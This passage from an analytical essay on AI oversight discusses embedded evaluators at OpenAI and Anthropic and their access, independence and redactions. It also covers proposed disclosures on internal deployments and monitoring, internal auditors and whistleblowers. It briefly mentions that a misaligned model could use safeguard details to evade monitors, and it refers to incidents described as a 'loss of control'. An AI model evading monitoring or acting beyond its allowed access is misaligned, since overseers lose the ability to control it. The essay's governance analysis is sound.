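The new agreements are still better than OpenAI's earlier pilot. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's AI monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Company staff accompanied them, and their OpenAI-issued devices stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI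 had redacted, whereas Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affect their conclusions. If all six of Apollo's staff work full time, they will spend about 17 times as many person-days inside the company as the two researchers did.

| Test | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Anthropic chose METR but can't veto its findings | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview | OpenAI approves the team and decides on requests for more access; Transluce takes no payment |
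| Secrecy | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can have evidence redacted, and Apollo can explain the effect | No public results on internal-only models |
| Security | Company hardware and office space | Work inside OpenAI with limited access | Company devices and workspace |
| Power to stop training, use or release | None announced | None announced | None announced, but Transluce can take concerns to the board committee |

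No evaluator appears to have the power to stop anything. This is defensible because six visiting evaluators shouldn't run a company's research, and an evaluator who could halt training might face even more pressure over access. But someone outside management should have that power. A board committee is a reasonable first choice if it gets the warning quickly and is willing to overrule the chief executive. Amodei's proposed legislation would give the power to a public authority, which could use the evaluators' evidence.

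Voluntary access is also weak because a company can decline to renew it. Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have expressed general support for embedded assessments, and Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. As of early December, none of these other companies appears to have announced an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic.

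### What companies could disclose themselves

An evaluator can examine a company's secrets and publish only a conclusion, as *We need 3rd party training run assessments* recommends. This protects the company's methods, but readers have to trust the evaluator. If the company also made regular disclosures, readers could compare them with the conclusion.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes disclosures in four areas. On capabilities, a company would explain how its internal models differ from its public ones and report their scores on a few relevant benchmarks. On use, it would say what work the models do and whether they run without human direction for seconds, hours or days. On safeguards, it would describe its monitoring and how it tests that monitoring by trying to defeat it. On governance, it would say roughly how many employees have access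 and which uses it forbids.

The proposal also covers released models if the company uses them for sensitive work such as training or evaluating other models. This is sensible because an agent with access to the training system can do damage whether or not customers can use the same model.

Companies would publish summaries and give the details confidentially to regulators or trusted outsiders. Publishing everything could help competitors, and a detailed description of the safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. Companies would report benchmark scores after each major model update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Reporting after updates matters more than the 90-day limit, since Mythos Preview was inside Anthropic for only 42 days before its announcement.

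The most useful single figure is probably the share of changes to a company's training system that a human expert reviews. Disclosing it would reveal little about how the company trains its models, and a fall from, say, 80% to 20% would show that people were checking much less of the work. A company could inflate the figure by counting a quick glance as a review, so an embedded evaluator should check a sample of the reviews.

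### Internal auditors and whistleblowers

A company can also employ internal auditors, who check whether other teams follow its rules and report to the board instead of the managers they are checking. They can stay for years, read internal messages and see secrets that the company would never show an outsider. For example, they could find out why OpenAI was slow to stop the run of 20 September after its monitoring raised an alert. Merely expecting an audit tends to improve employees' performance, according to research cited in the disclosure proposal.

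The company pays its internal auditors and can dismiss them, and the public may never see their reports. Internal auditors are best at checking whether staff followed the rules. If the rules themselves are too weak, an outside evaluator is more likely to say so publicly.

Both kinds of auditor depend on employees telling them where to look. Charnock and colleagues expect staff to tell evaluators things in informal conversation that they haven't raised with management. Apollo's agreement makes this difficult, because if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about a manager's decision therefore couldn't discuss it with Apollo in confidence. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, which would fix this.

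OpenAI's recent firing of three safety researchers may also discourage people from speaking. According to thezvi, the three had been closely involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. The stated reason for the firings was that they had shared information inappropriately in some way during an outside safety collaboration. The three now say the company is retreating from Altman's promise. They have an obvious grievance, and outsiders can't tell whether the firings were justified. Even so, employees deciding how much to tell an evaluator will probably remember the firings.

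A company could reduce that fear by stating in writing that staff may discuss any safety concern with an embedded evaluator, and by letting the evaluator keep their names confidential. The evaluator would still have to protect trade secrets and check each claim before publishing it.

Outsiders can also seek this information through the courts. A court can make a company produce records it would not give an evaluator, although the order may come years after the events in question. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. OpenAI can contest these allegations.
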